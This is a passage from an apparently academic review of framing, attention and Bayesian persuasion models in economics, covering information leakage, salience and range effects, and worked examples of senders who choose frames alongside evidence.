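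Defining utility on language is not enough for this model to produce equivalence framing. If 600 people are at risk, "exactly 200 will live" and "exactly 400 will die" are true in the same cases. If the language contains both sentences, every situation includes either both or neither, so utility cannot depend on which wording is used.

A theorist could reproduce the disease problem with two languages, one whose sentences are only about survivors and one whose sentences are only about deaths. But Bjorndahl and colleagues treat a change of language as a change of game, and their definition does not link the utilities in the two games. The theorist would therefore need a further theory, such as prospect theory, to predict which way the choice will shift. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of the field, notes that Ahn and Ergin's model captures framing without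 modelling language explicitly.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Salant and Rubinstein's model, like Ahn and Ergin's, assumes that a frame gives the listener no useful information. In ordinary conversation it often does, because speakers have reasons for their choice of words. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, introduce a stricter standard, information equivalence, which two frames meet only if listeners can infer nothing relevant to their choice from which one the speaker uses. Logically equivalent frames can fail this test, and when they do, a framing effect may be a reasonable response to evidence.

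Suppose a doctor quotes a treatment's survival rate 80 percent of the time when it is better than the usual treatment, and 40 percent of the time when it is worse. Otherwise, she quotes the death rate. Her patient initially thinks the treatment has a 0.5 chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, his probability should become:

- after a survival rate, 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3
- after a death rate, 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 1/4

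These posteriors average to his prior, since 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5. The doctor's habits of speech therefore form a signal in the Bayesian persuasion sense, with the two frames as its messages. If the patient accepts the treatment only after hearing its survival rate, his choice may still be consistent with both belief sufficiency and fixed utility.

Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed in 2003 that speakers and listeners behave in this way. Speakers were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had previously been full. Listeners who read that a glass was half empty tended to infer that it had been full. They were also more likely to infer that an old treatment saved fewer people than a new one when the new one was described as having a "50% survival rate" rather than a "50% mortality rate".

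Sher and McKenzie tested the same inference with real cups. Each participant poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both were half full. When the experimenters then asked for "a half-empty cup", participants were more likely to hand over the one that had been full. They did not know the purpose of the experiment, so they were less likely to be trying to give the expected answer.

Frames can also reveal a speaker's opinion. In an earlier study, people playing the role of supervisors gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie asked other participants to describe a team's record to a manager, and these participants were more likely to mention the number of successes if the team was strong. The supervisors who gave more money after reading about successes may therefore have been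 responding to an implicit recommendation.

These experiments leave open whether the inferences cause framing effects. People might prefer "75% lean" beef to "25% fat" beef because, as Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise the traditional view, "lean" has more positive associations. According to query theory, the word "lean" might lead people to think of the beef's good points first. Leong (2017) and three co-authors tested the role of inference with a basketball player who had either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". They used three groups:

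1. One group read either description and rated the player's value to a team. Ratings were higher among those who read about the shots he had made.
2. Another group read either description and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read about the shots he had made gave lower estimates for typical players.
3. The last group read that he had made 40 percent and missed 60 percent, so they saw no one-sided frame. Each of them also saw an estimate from someone in the second group, and they rated the player more highly if it came from someone who had read about shots made.

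The inferences were therefore enough to produce the effect without the frame. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect, probably because they already knew what a typical player could do. Basketball knowledge made no difference to the size of the effect when the same people were given a medical problem.

Leakage is a good explanation of many effects in which the frame describes one number for one option. But leakage depends on how the speaker normally chooses frames. If a drug company quotes survival rates for every product, a patient who knows this should learn nothing from the company's choice of words, and his probability should stay at 0.5. If he still responds to the wording, either he has misjudged the company or the message is affecting him in some way other than by changing his beliefs. Researchers could test for such an effect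 by telling participants that a coin toss decided which wording they would read.

### Effects that leakage does not explain

The disease problem is harder to explain this way, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established a leakage account of it. Both programmes are described in the same frame, so the word "saved" would have to convey information that favours the sure programme over the gamble.

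David Mandel offers a different explanation, also based on beliefs. He argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". Suppose they expect the sure programme to leave 250 survivors in the first version and 150 in the second, and the gamble to leave 200 on average in both. Someone who only wanted to save as many people as possible would then choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. Mandel predicts that adding the word "exactly" will eliminate the effect, as Data Colada, a blog on research methods, explains.

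Anton Kühberger eliminated the framing effect in a 1995 study by describing the sure programme in full, for instance by saying that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. That result fits Mandel's explanation, but it also fits prospect theory, since the full description mentions both the gain and the loss. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that Mandel's explanation can account for risky choices in general. Similar effects occur with gambles for money, where it would be odd to read a sure gain of $240 as "at least $240".

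Other evidence comes from people who respond to both versions. In the recent rerun of the disease problem, about 20 percent made different choices in the two versions. In another experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, 45 percent of participants gave different ratings to beef that was "85% lean" and beef that was "15% fat". The experimenters then showed them the two descriptions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and invited them to change their answers. Only 15 percent of all participants did, so at least 30 percent still gave the same beef two different ratings. Leakage could explain this only if those participants imagined that two speakers with different views had described the beef.

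The clearest case against a belief-based explanation is a pair of choices that Tversky and Kahneman offered to 150 people:

| Decision | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Gain $240 (84% chose this) | 25% chance to gain $1,000 (16%) |
| Losses | Lose $750 (13%) | 75% chance to lose $1,000 (87%) |

Participants saw both decisions before making either, and 73 percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss. This pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss together give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way, but only 3 percent chose them. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

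The odds and amounts were explicit, so it is hard to see what belief would justify choosing the worse pair. A modified version with real money produced similar choices. McKenzie and colleagues accept that such combinations are errors, but question whether comparable situations arise outside the laboratory. If so, a sender could exploit them by presenting two decisions separately. This would violate belief sufficiency without necessarily changing how much anyone values money.

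### Whether framing effects can be rational

A choice can depend on wording without being a mistake, even when the wording carries no information. McKenzie and colleagues argue that description invariance presupposes complete preferences. Suppose a shopper judges products on two attributes and thinks the first matters between two and three times as much as the second. She should prefer a product that scores 5 on both to one that scores 4 and 6. But her values do not determine whether she should prefer the 5-and-5 product to one that scores 4 and 7.5. If her choice between those two changes with the frame, neither choice goes against her values.

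The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the stronger claim that a rational person with an unresolved conflict between two values may favour a different option under each frame, because he appreciates both values. Jean-Paul Sartre described such a conflict in a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying at home to support his mother. One description of the choice may bring out his duty to society, and another his duty as a son. Bermúdez argues that a rational person in this position needs to look at the choice under several frames and think critically about what the frames share and where they differ.

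One reply is that this defence covers fewer cases than it seems to. Bermúdez applies it to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but does not use it to explain simple risky choices such as the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues, who are sympathetic to his view, say that much more work is needed to show that any particular framing effect reflects this kind of flexibility. Each participant in the original disease experiment saw only one version of the problem, so the experiment gives no evidence that participants compared perspectives.

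In defense of description invariance, Tversky and Kahneman reply that people want to obey it once they see both versions and are puzzled by their own inconsistency, but they did not publish data on this. In a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, 47 to 69 percent of those who had shown the effect in the disease problem, depending on the experiment, agreed that they should treat the two versions alike. In the recent rerun, McKenzie and colleagues gave participants an argument for description invariance and another for seeing a problem from multiple perspectives. Neither argument had much effect on how reasonable participants thought it was to choose differently in the two versions.

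Even if Bermúdez is right that the student reasons well, the student's behaviour does not fit Bayesian persuasion. The student can know all the facts and still choose differently under the two descriptions, which violates belief sufficiency. Bermúdez's argument also would not justify a recruiter in describing the choice only as a matter of duty to society, because the student needs to consider both descriptions.

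## Messages that shift attention between attributes

A recruiter can sway a student by dwelling on one attribute of the options, such as service to the country, and saying little about the others. He does not have to redescribe the choice in equivalent words. An estate agent does much the same when she talks about the garden and not the price. The listener may learn nothing from such a message. If it still changes his choice, it may have changed the decision weights he gives to the attributes.

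In several economic models, these weights depend on what a person is comparing. The models differ in which attributes gain weight and in whether the result counts as a mistake.

### Salience and the price of wine

The best-known model is in *Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013). Each product has a quality q and a price p, both measured in dollars and known to the consumer. Without any distortion, she values a product at q − p.

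Her attention goes to whichever attribute of a product stands out more from the average of the options. If a is the product's level on an attribute and ā is the average level, one suitable salience function is:

σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| ÷ (a + ā)

Under this function, an attribute becomes more salient as its level moves away from the average, which Bordalo and colleagues call ordering. It becomes less salient if its level and the average rise by the same amount, which they call diminishing sensitivity. For example, a $10 difference is easier to notice between $10 and $20 than between $50 and $60.

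The consumer multiplies the more salient attribute by 2/(1 + δ) and the other by 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ is greater than 0 and at most 1. When δ is 1, both weights are 1 and salience distorts nothing. As δ approaches 0, she comes close to ignoring the less salient attribute.

Bordalo and colleagues' example is a choice between a French wine of quality 30 and an Australian wine of quality 20. They cost $20 and $10 in a shop, and a restaurant adds $40 to each price. The weighted values below assume that δ is 1/3, which gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5:

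| | Price | q − p | Salience of quality | Salience of price | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, French | 20 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.14 | −15 |
| Shop, Australian | 10 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | −5 |
| Restaurant, French | 60 | −30 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 15 |
| Restaurant, Australian | 50 | −30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 5 |

A consumer buys the Australian wine in the shop because price stands out there, but orders the French one in the restaurant because quality stands out. In both places, the two wines have equal undistorted value.

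In the table, she has to buy one of the wines. With the same δ, she makes the same choices if she is also free to buy nothing. In the restaurant, she then pays $60 for a bottle worth $30 to her.

A version of the model with expected prices comes closer to persuasion than the shop and restaurant example, in which the actual prices differ. In this version, the average includes both the prices the consumer expected and the prices she finds. Suppose a wine list prices the French wine at $80 and the Australian at $70. A diner who expected those prices focuses on quality and orders the French wine. A diner who expected $60 and $50 focuses on the price of the French wine and orders the Australian. A restaurant could therefore sell more French wine by publishing its prices in advance. When they order, the two diners see the same list and have the same beliefs about the wines, so their different choices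 violate belief sufficiency.

*Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (2012), by the same economists, models choices between gambles. It replaces the true probabilities with decision weights that favour salient payoffs, so a person could know the odds exactly and still choose as if a striking outcome were more likely than it is.

### Focusing and relative thinking

Two other models link an attribute's weight to its range, which is the difference in utility between the best and worst levels on offer. In both, a person multiplies each attribute's utility by its weight and adds the results.

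In *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, Kőszegi and Szeidl assume that people give an attribute more weight when the options differ more on it. For example, someone comparing California with the Midwest may think mostly about the climate, where the two differ a lot, and neglect the many parts of life that are similar in both.

In *A Model of Relative Thinking*, Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019) assume that people give an attribute less weight when its range across the options is wider, because a fixed difference looks smaller next to a larger one. An extra $5,000 in salary seems a lot when job offers run from $108,000 to $113,000, and less when they run from $68,000 to $153,000. They also assume that the weight falls more slowly than the range grows, so someone who prefers apples to oranges still takes an apple when choosing between the two.

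One of Bushong and colleagues' examples separates the two theories. A worker values each day off as much as $1,000 of salary:

| Job | Salary | Days off | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $100,000 | 199 | $299,000 |
| Y | $110,000 | 189 | $299,000 |
| Z | $120,000 | 119 | $239,000 |

If only X and Y are available, both attributes have a range of $10,000 and the worker is indifferent. Adding Z widens the range of salaries to $20,000 and the range of days off to the equivalent of $80,000. Moving from X to Y gains $10,000 of salary and loses $10,000 worth of days off, so the choice depends on which attribute now has more weight. With invented weights, the theories give:

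| Theory | Weight on salary | Weight on days off | Change in weighted value from X to Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing | 1.2 | 1.5 | 12,000 − 15,000 = −3,000 | X |
| Relative thinking | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8,000 − 5,000 = +3,000 | Y |

Nobody takes job Z in either case, but its presence settles the choice between the other two.

The theories also make different predictions about the wines if buying nothing counts as an option. Quality then has a range of 30 in both places, while price has a range of 20 in the shop and 60 in the restaurant. Under relative thinking, buyers give price less weight in the restaurant, which favours the French wine there, as salience theory also predicts. Under focusing, they give price more weight there, which favours the Australian wine.

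### Experiments on range

Bushong and colleagues tested their theory by asking people to imagine buying a phone. One group had expected to pay between $490 and $510 and to spend between 5 and 55 minutes in the shop. Another had expected to pay between $190 and $810 and to spend between 15 and 45 minutes. Everyone then read that the phone cost $500, that half an hour had passed, and that a 15-minute survey would save them $5. In the group with the narrow price range, 58 percent said they would fill in the survey, compared with 44 percent in the other group. This supports relative thinking, though the choices were hypothetical.

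Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, found a similar result in a laboratory experiment that varied the prices of better and worse versions of several products. When a price increase widened the range of prices, people bought more. He estimates that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17 percent more.

Other experiments support focusing. Andersson, Carlson and Wengström (2021) found in *Differences Attract* that people were more likely to choose an option when the experimenters added alternatives that widened the range of values on its strongest attribute. The effect was weaker when participants saw numbers instead of graphs.

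Bushong and colleagues suggested that relative thinking might dominate in simple choices and focusing in complicated ones. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested this with paid work. Participants ranked four contracts. Two were always the same, offering £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and £2.70 for 12. The other two, one obviously good and one obviously bad, widened the range of either pay or counting tasks without changing the averages. Some participants saw longer contracts that also included translating numbers and waiting at a screen. In a later experiment, participants could earn a bonus for ranking the short contracts within 30 seconds.

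If a wide range attracts attention, more people should prefer the lower-paid contract when the range of counting is wide, because that contract involves less counting. The results were:

| Contracts | Preferred the lower-paid contract, wide range of counting | Preferred it, wide range of pay | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.9 |
| Four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% | 12.9 |
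| Two attributes, with time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% | 9.5 |

The 0.9-point difference could easily be chance, but the two larger differences support focusing. The evidence is stronger for complexity than for time pressure. Bondi and colleagues designed the time-pressure experiment after seeing the other results, and they found only weak evidence that time pressure itself changed the size of the effect (p = 0.08).

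Bondi and colleagues did not find relative thinking in any of these experiments, although their two-attribute design closely followed one in which Bushong and colleagues had found an effect of about 11 points. The earlier participants came from a different website and had more tasks to consider, but Bondi and colleagues say they can only speculate about why the results differed. A seller who widens the range of prices for a simple product therefore cannot be sure whether customers will care more or less about price.

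### How a sender can move the weights

The simplest way to shift attention is to name an attribute. Bordalo and colleagues calculate salience from prices and qualities alone, so their model has no term for a shopkeeper's remarks. But suppose he could give quality a weight of 1.5 and price a weight of 0.5 by praising the flavour of both wines. At shop prices, the French wine would then be worth 1.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 35 to the customer and the Australian 25, so she would buy the French. He could not sell her a wine that was both worse and more expensive than the other, as long as the same positive weights applied to both.

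A sender can also change what counts as one attribute. Suppose a training course takes 10 units of effort now and brings 1 unit of benefit in each of the next 12 months. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's model, each month can be a separate attribute. If an attribute's weight equals its range, the effort counts for 10 × 10 = 100 and the benefits for only 12 × 1 × 1 = 12. If the trainer gets the customer to think of the benefits as a single goal, they count for 12 × 12 = 144, and she signs up.

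A 2022 experiment by Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt and others, which Bondi and colleagues describe, provides some evidence for this. People agreed to too much overtime when it was spread over many days and the bonus came all at once. But under relative thinking, the trainer should do the opposite and list the benefits one by one, because benefits of 2 and 3 on separate attributes beat a single benefit of 5.

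Another method is to add a decoy, an option that few people will choose but that changes how the others look. Suppose the wine shop adds a third bottle of quality 30 that costs $30. The French wine's price now equals the average of $20, while its quality is above the new average of 26.7. Its quality therefore stands out, and the customer switches from the Australian wine to the French. In salience theory, decoys of this kind help the better and more expensive product but not the cheaper one. Bordalo and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of experiments that found the same asymmetry.

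A retailer can also create a flattering comparison by advertising a high regular price and then holding a sale. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, a shopper with a δ of 0.75 would normally pay at most $30 for a lamp that is worth $30 to her. If the shop holds a sale half the time and sets the regular price anywhere between $40 and $240, she will pay up to 30 ÷ 0.75 = $40 during the sale. She knows how often the sales happen, so the shop has not misled her about prices. This does not work for metro tickets and other goods that many sellers offer, because identical products differ only in price, so price stands out.

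### A mistake, a passing preference or a rational response

Whether such messages change preferences depends on what the weights represent. Kőszegi and Szeidl treat the weights as a source of mistakes. In their model, a person has fixed tastes, and her focus distorts how she sees the options when she chooses, but not how much she enjoys what she gets. They cite a study in which new university students predicted how happy they would be in different dormitories. The predictions depended heavily on location, which varied a lot between dormitories, but the happiness of students who had lived there did not show the same pattern.

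On this reading, the receiver's utility function stays fixed and her beliefs may be correct, but she does not maximize her expected utility. Belief sufficiency fails because two messages that lead to the same posterior can direct her attention to different attributes. Free information is also no longer guaranteed not to hurt her in expectation, since the proof requires that she take the best action after every message.

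A second possibility is that the weights are her preferences for as long as they last. The student may really care more about his country while the recruiter is talking, much as a dimension in Dietrich and List's model can start to motivate a person when its weight goes from zero to one. A similar question arises when researchers who study how news stories frame political issues measure how important people consider each of their beliefs. If the weights are preferences, a message that changes them violates both belief sufficiency and fixed utility.

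The choice alone cannot show whether it was a mistake or a passing preference, because the weighted sum is the same in both cases. Signs of a mistake would be that the person disowns the choice once she sees how the comparison influenced her, or that the extra weight she gave an attribute has no effect on how much she enjoys it. The dormitory study suggests a mistake, though it measured predictions of happiness, not choices. It is also weak evidence about the student, who may have reasons to serve his country that have nothing to do with his own happiness.

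Giving attributes different weights may also be rational. Someone who does not know how much an attribute should matter to her can treat the available options as evidence. If she assumes that the difference in value between the best and worst options is about the same on every attribute, she should care less about each unit of an attribute when its range is wide. Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026) generalize this idea in *Reference Points as Information*. In their model, people are unsure what an option is worth to them but can often tell whether it is better or worse than a reference point. A Bayesian who updates on such comparisons can show both decoy effects and range effects.

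If this is right, a decoy changes the receiver's beliefs about what she values, and belief sufficiency holds. Bayes plausibility also limits what the sender can achieve, as long as the receiver knows how he chooses the options. A shopper who knew that the shop adds a $30 bottle however good the other wines are would learn nothing from seeing it.

Bushong and colleagues accept that people sometimes make such inferences but doubt that those inferences explain most range effects. Similar effects occur with money and probabilities, which are easy to evaluate, and with percentage scores, which people know run from 0 to 100.

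Bondi and colleagues prefer a different rational explanation, in which examining an attribute takes effort. A rational person would then examine the attributes with the widest ranges first, since those probably matter most, and rely on prior beliefs about the rest. More attributes or less time would leave more attributes unexamined, which fits the results in the table. But Bondi and colleagues add that large differences may simply attract attention, so their data do not show that the participants were reasoning.

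When attention takes effort, a person's choice still follows from her posterior, but two messages with the same content can produce different posteriors if one makes an attribute easier to examine. Belief sufficiency therefore holds for the information she takes in but not for everything in the message, so a sender who knows only the content cannot predict her choice.

The lamp sale is the clearest case of a mistake, at least in the model. The shopper knows what the lamp is worth to her and how often the price changes, so she has nothing left to infer or examine, yet she still pays up to $10 too much.

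### Can flexible weights explain anything?

If a theorist can set the attribute weights after seeing what a person chose, the theory rules out very little. Cunningham (2016), in *Relative Thinking*, points out that theorists have drawn opposite principles from similar examples. Some hold that people become less sensitive to an attribute as its range widens, and others that they become more sensitive. The theorist also has to decide what the attributes are and which options the person is comparing.

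Kőszegi and Szeidl acknowledge that both of these come from outside their theory. They propose settling the attributes in advance for each type of problem. The attributes would be individual dates in choices over time, individual people in choices that affect several people, and quality and price in markets. They admit that this has a drawback, since an assistant professor may think of tenure as one achievement rather than a stream of yearly benefits.

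Some predictions of salience theory can be tested without knowing what a customer expected to pay or exactly how good she thinks each product is. Suppose that a shop sells two products and repeatedly raises both prices by the same amount, while customers' expectations stay fixed. Under the theory, a customer's choice between the products can change at most twice. If she switched from the cheaper product to the better one, back to the cheaper one, and then to the better one again, the theory would be wrong.

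For models based on range, a researcher can first measure a person's tastes using choices between two options that each have one advantage over the other. The weights do not distort these choices, because the person picks the option with the larger advantage under both Bushong and colleagues' theory and Kőszegi and Szeidl's. The researcher can then use further choices to test whether a wider range raises or lowers an attribute's weight. Bushong and colleagues note that this procedure could prove either theory wrong.

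Bondi and colleagues (2025) conclude that no theory can explain their data if it assumes that weights always rise or always fall with range, regardless of the number of attributes. They suggest multiplying a weight that rises with range by another that falls. The product could fit almost any experiment on range unless the theorist also specifies how each part depends on the number of attributes and the time available.

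A claim about a particular message is easier to test because it also implies something about choices the sender never mentioned. If praise of the French wine's flavour worked by giving quality more weight, the customer should also become willing to pay more for quality in other wines. If she pays more only for the French one, she probably took the praise as evidence about that bottle.

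## The sender's problem when a message also shifts utilities

If a shopkeeper's praise makes a customer care more about quality in every wine, he can influence her through his choice of wording as well as his choice of evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method can handle both choices if the customer's action may depend on both the wording and her posterior belief.

Suppose that each frame f gives the receiver a utility function u_f(a, ω), and that the sender knows this function for every frame. The sender's own utility does not depend on the frame. Let v_f(μ) be his expected utility when the receiver holds posterior μ and chooses an action to maximize expected u_f. The best he can do depends on whether he must use the same frame for every message. The two results below and their fund and judge examples are original to this reference, but they use only Kamenica and Gentzkow's method.

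### One frame for every message

A company may have to print one slogan on all its packaging, and a prosecutor may have to settle on a theme for the trial before the test results arrive. The frame is then the same in every state, so the receiver learns nothing from it. Once the sender has picked f, he faces an ordinary receiver with utility u_f, and the most he can get is V_f(μ₀), the concave closure of v_f at the prior μ₀. He compares the frames and takes the best:

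value with one frame = the largest V_f(μ₀) over all frames f

Choosing the frame at random would not help the sender, because the average of his values across frames cannot exceed the largest. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *Information Design with Large Language Models* for a sender who combines a slogan with a signal, though their slogans change the receiver's prior, not her utilities.

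### A different frame for each message

A salesman talking to a customer can adapt his pitch to the news. Each message is then a pair, made up of some evidence and a frame, and the receiver updates on the whole pair. If the salesman uses one pitch more often in good times, hearing it is evidence of good times. The argument has four steps:

1. Bayes plausibility applies to these pairs as it does to any other messages, so the posteriors they produce average to the prior.
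2. At posterior μ, no frame can give the sender more than v*(μ), the largest v_f(μ) over all frames. The function v* is the upper envelope of the functions v_f.
3. His expected utility is therefore at most an average of v* over posteriors that average to the prior, so it cannot exceed the concave closure of v* at the prior.
4. He can reach this limit. He picks a signal that produces the posteriors he needs, with one message for each, and always gives a message the frame that works best at its posterior. Since the message determines the frame, the frame adds no information and the posteriors stay where they were.

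value with matched frames = the concave closure of v* at μ₀

This is at least as high as the value with one frame, because v* is at least as high as every v_f at every posterior, so its closure is at least as high as every V_f. The two values are equal if the same frame is best at every posterior.

*A Concavification Approach to Ambiguous Persuasion* (2021) has a result of the same form for senders who can leave the receiver with a set of possible beliefs instead of a single posterior. At each probability distribution, the sender's value function takes the maximum over all the sets that contain that distribution. The value of the best policy is the concave closure of this function at the prior.

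### A fund with two pitches

Suppose a salesman earns 1 each time a customer buys into a fund. He can pitch the fund as growth or as protection. Under the growth pitch, owning it is worth 1 to her in a boom and −4 in a slump. Under the protection pitch, these values are reversed. Not buying is worth 0 in every case. She therefore buys under the growth pitch if she thinks a boom has a probability of 0.8 or more, and under the protection pitch if she thinks it has a probability of 0.2 or less. The salesman's value functions are:

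| Customer's probability of a boom | Growth pitch | Protection pitch | Upper envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At a prior of 0.5, neither pitch sells the fund without evidence. If the salesman must use the growth pitch throughout, he can sell with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. The protection pitch gives the same probability, since the customer then buys only if the probability of a slump is at least 0.8.

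With matched pitches, he always sells. For example, he can use the growth pitch in 80 percent of booms and 20 percent of slumps, and the protection pitch the rest of the time. The customer's probability of a boom is then 0.8 after the growth pitch and 0.2 after the protection pitch, so she buys after either pitch.

He could also tell her which state has occurred and choose the pitch to suit it. He would then not need the commitment that Bayesian persuasion assumes, because he makes a sale in every state by telling the truth and could not gain by lying.

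Dütting and colleagues leave frames that vary with the state out of their model, partly because they consider them "functionally no different than signaling". That is reasonable if frames affect only beliefs, but the matched pitches also change the customer's utilities. They therefore do better than signaling alone, which could not sell the fund with a probability above 0.625 if she always judged it as growth.

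The example also shows that recommending an action is no longer enough. The salesman has to say "buy for growth" or "buy for protection", because if he said only "buy" in every state, the customer's probability would stay at 0.5 and she would refuse under either pitch.

The customer never does worse by buying than by refusing, judged by the utility she has when she decides. But because she always buys, her expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5 by the growth standard, and also −1.5 by the protection standard. If she had never met the salesman, it would have been 0 by either standard.

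### The judge under a different frame

The prosecutor gains nothing from varying the frame with the evidence, because the frame that makes the judge most willing to convict is best for him at every posterior. Suppose he opens the trial with a speech about the victims of criminals whom courts wrongly set free. The judge learns nothing about this defendant, but the speech lowers the probability of guilt she requires to convict from 0.5 to 0.4.

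With a threshold of t, the highest possible conviction rate is 0.3 ÷ t, as long as t is at least 0.3. The prosecutor's best investigation still implicates every guilty defendant, and it now implicates more innocent ones. For 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty, the results are:

| Judge's threshold | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Innocent acquitted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
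| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 55 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

If the speech lowers the judge's threshold to 0.4, it secures no convictions on its own, because her prior is only 0.3. The investigation alone would secure 60 convictions, and the two together secure 75. If the speech lowers the threshold to 0.3, the judge convicts everyone on her prior, so the prosecutor needs no evidence.

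Measured by the judge's original utility function, her expected utility falls from 0.7 to 0.55 when the threshold is 0.4, and to 0.3 when it is 0.3. The guarantee that free information cannot make her worse off fails because, by that measure, she no longer takes the best action after each message. With a threshold of 0.4, the defendant is guilty with probability 0.4 after the message g, so she convicts when acquitting would be right 60 percent of the time. This loses her an expected 0.2 in the 75 percent of cases where she receives g, or 0.15 on average across all cases.

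If the same trials are evaluated with the framed utility function instead, the investigation leaves the judge no worse off. A threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a loss of 0.4 from convicting an innocent person and 0.6 from acquitting a guilty one. Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. With it, she convicts 45 innocent people out of every 100 defendants, for an expected loss of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. She is also no worse off at a threshold of 0.3, where the losses are 0.3 and 0.7 and her expected loss is 0.21 whether she convicts everyone or acquits everyone.

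A bribe could produce the same verdicts. *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (2019) extends persuasion models to senders who can also pay the receiver for following a recommendation. If a judge with her original utilities received a payment worth 0.2 to her for each conviction, she would convict when μ + 0.2 is at least 1 − μ, so her threshold would again be 0.4. She would be right 55 percent of the time and collect 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 on average, for a total of 0.7. Measured by her original utility, the bribe exactly compensates her for the extra wrong verdicts, whereas the speech gives her nothing.

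### The same verdicts from a different prior

The judge's verdicts alone cannot show whether the speech changed her utilities or her beliefs. The change in beliefs that would have the same effect on verdicts as lowering the threshold is easiest to find using odds, the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio L, the probability of the message if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent.

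With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.4, the judge convicts when:

(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × L ≥ 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or L ≥ 14/9

With a threshold of 0.5 and some other prior p, she convicts when:

(p ÷ (1 − p)) × L ≥ 1

The two conditions are the same if p ÷ (1 − p) = 9/14, so p = 9/23, or about 0.39. Whatever investigation the prosecutor runs, a judge whose threshold has fallen to 0.4 convicts after exactly the same messages as a judge whose prior has risen from 0.30 to about 0.39.

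Dütting and colleagues' assumption that frames shift the prior would therefore fit the verdicts as well as a change in utilities does. But the two judges would give different answers if asked how often the prosecutor's investigation will implicate a defendant. The first would correctly say 75 percent, while the second would say 78 percent because she overestimates how many defendants are guilty.

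How the judge should regard the speech also depends on whether it changed her prior or her utilities. If it raised her prior, she still considers both kinds of error equally bad, and court statistics showing that 30 percent of defendants are guilty should restore her old verdicts. If it changed her utilities, she already accepts those statistics, so seeing them again would make no difference.

### Utilities that depend on the posterior

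Some messages affect people's wellbeing directly through what they come to believe. A patient may suffer from knowing that she is ill, whatever she does about it. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, model such cases with a utility function u(a, μ) that depends on both the action a and the posterior belief μ. With two states, the expected utility of a given action can then be a curve when plotted against the probability of one state, whereas in the standard model it is always a straight line.

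The standard method still works, because the receiver's action depends only on her posterior and the posteriors still average to the prior. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove this for a benevolent adviser, whose value function is the receiver's own utility. The same reasoning covers a sender with other aims. Suppose a judge grows angrier as her suspicion rises, and therefore convicts at any posterior of 0.4 or more. The prosecutor can get a 75 percent conviction rate, as he could with the speech, but he has to do it entirely with evidence, because a change in wording that left her posterior the same would not change her verdict.

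What fails in this model is the guarantee about free information. In one of Lipnowski and Mathevet's examples, a patient is either ill (θ = 1) or healthy (θ = 0) and chooses a treatment a between 0 and 1. She wants the treatment to match her condition, but she also finds uncertainty comforting:

u(a, μ) = k × μ(1 − μ) − the expected value of (θ − a)²

Suppose k and the patient's prior probability of illness are both 0.5. If her treatment is fixed at 0.5, her utility is −0.125 without any news and −0.25 if she learns the truth, so she would rather not know. If she can choose any treatment, learning the truth gives her a utility of 0, so she would rather know. Lipnowski and Mathevet call her psychologically averse to information but behaviourally fond of it.

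A doctor's best policy can be less obvious. Suppose that no treatment above 0.6 is available and that the patient's prior is 0.7, so that 70 out of 100 patients like her are ill. By Lipnowski and Mathevet's formula, the doctor should tell about 58 percent of the healthy patients that they need no treatment, and recommend the strongest treatment to everyone else. A patient who gets that recommendation thinks she is ill with probability 0.85. The expected utilities are:

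| Doctor's policy | Patient's expected utility |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | −0.115 |
| Tell every patient the truth | −0.112 |
| Reassure 58 percent of healthy patients | −0.104 |

The policy gives some patients very good news while sparing the rest certainty. Some healthy people also receive aggressive treatment under it, even though the doctor cares only about the patients' interests. In the published version, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) also consider temptation and conclude that someone who struggles with it should not know what he is missing.

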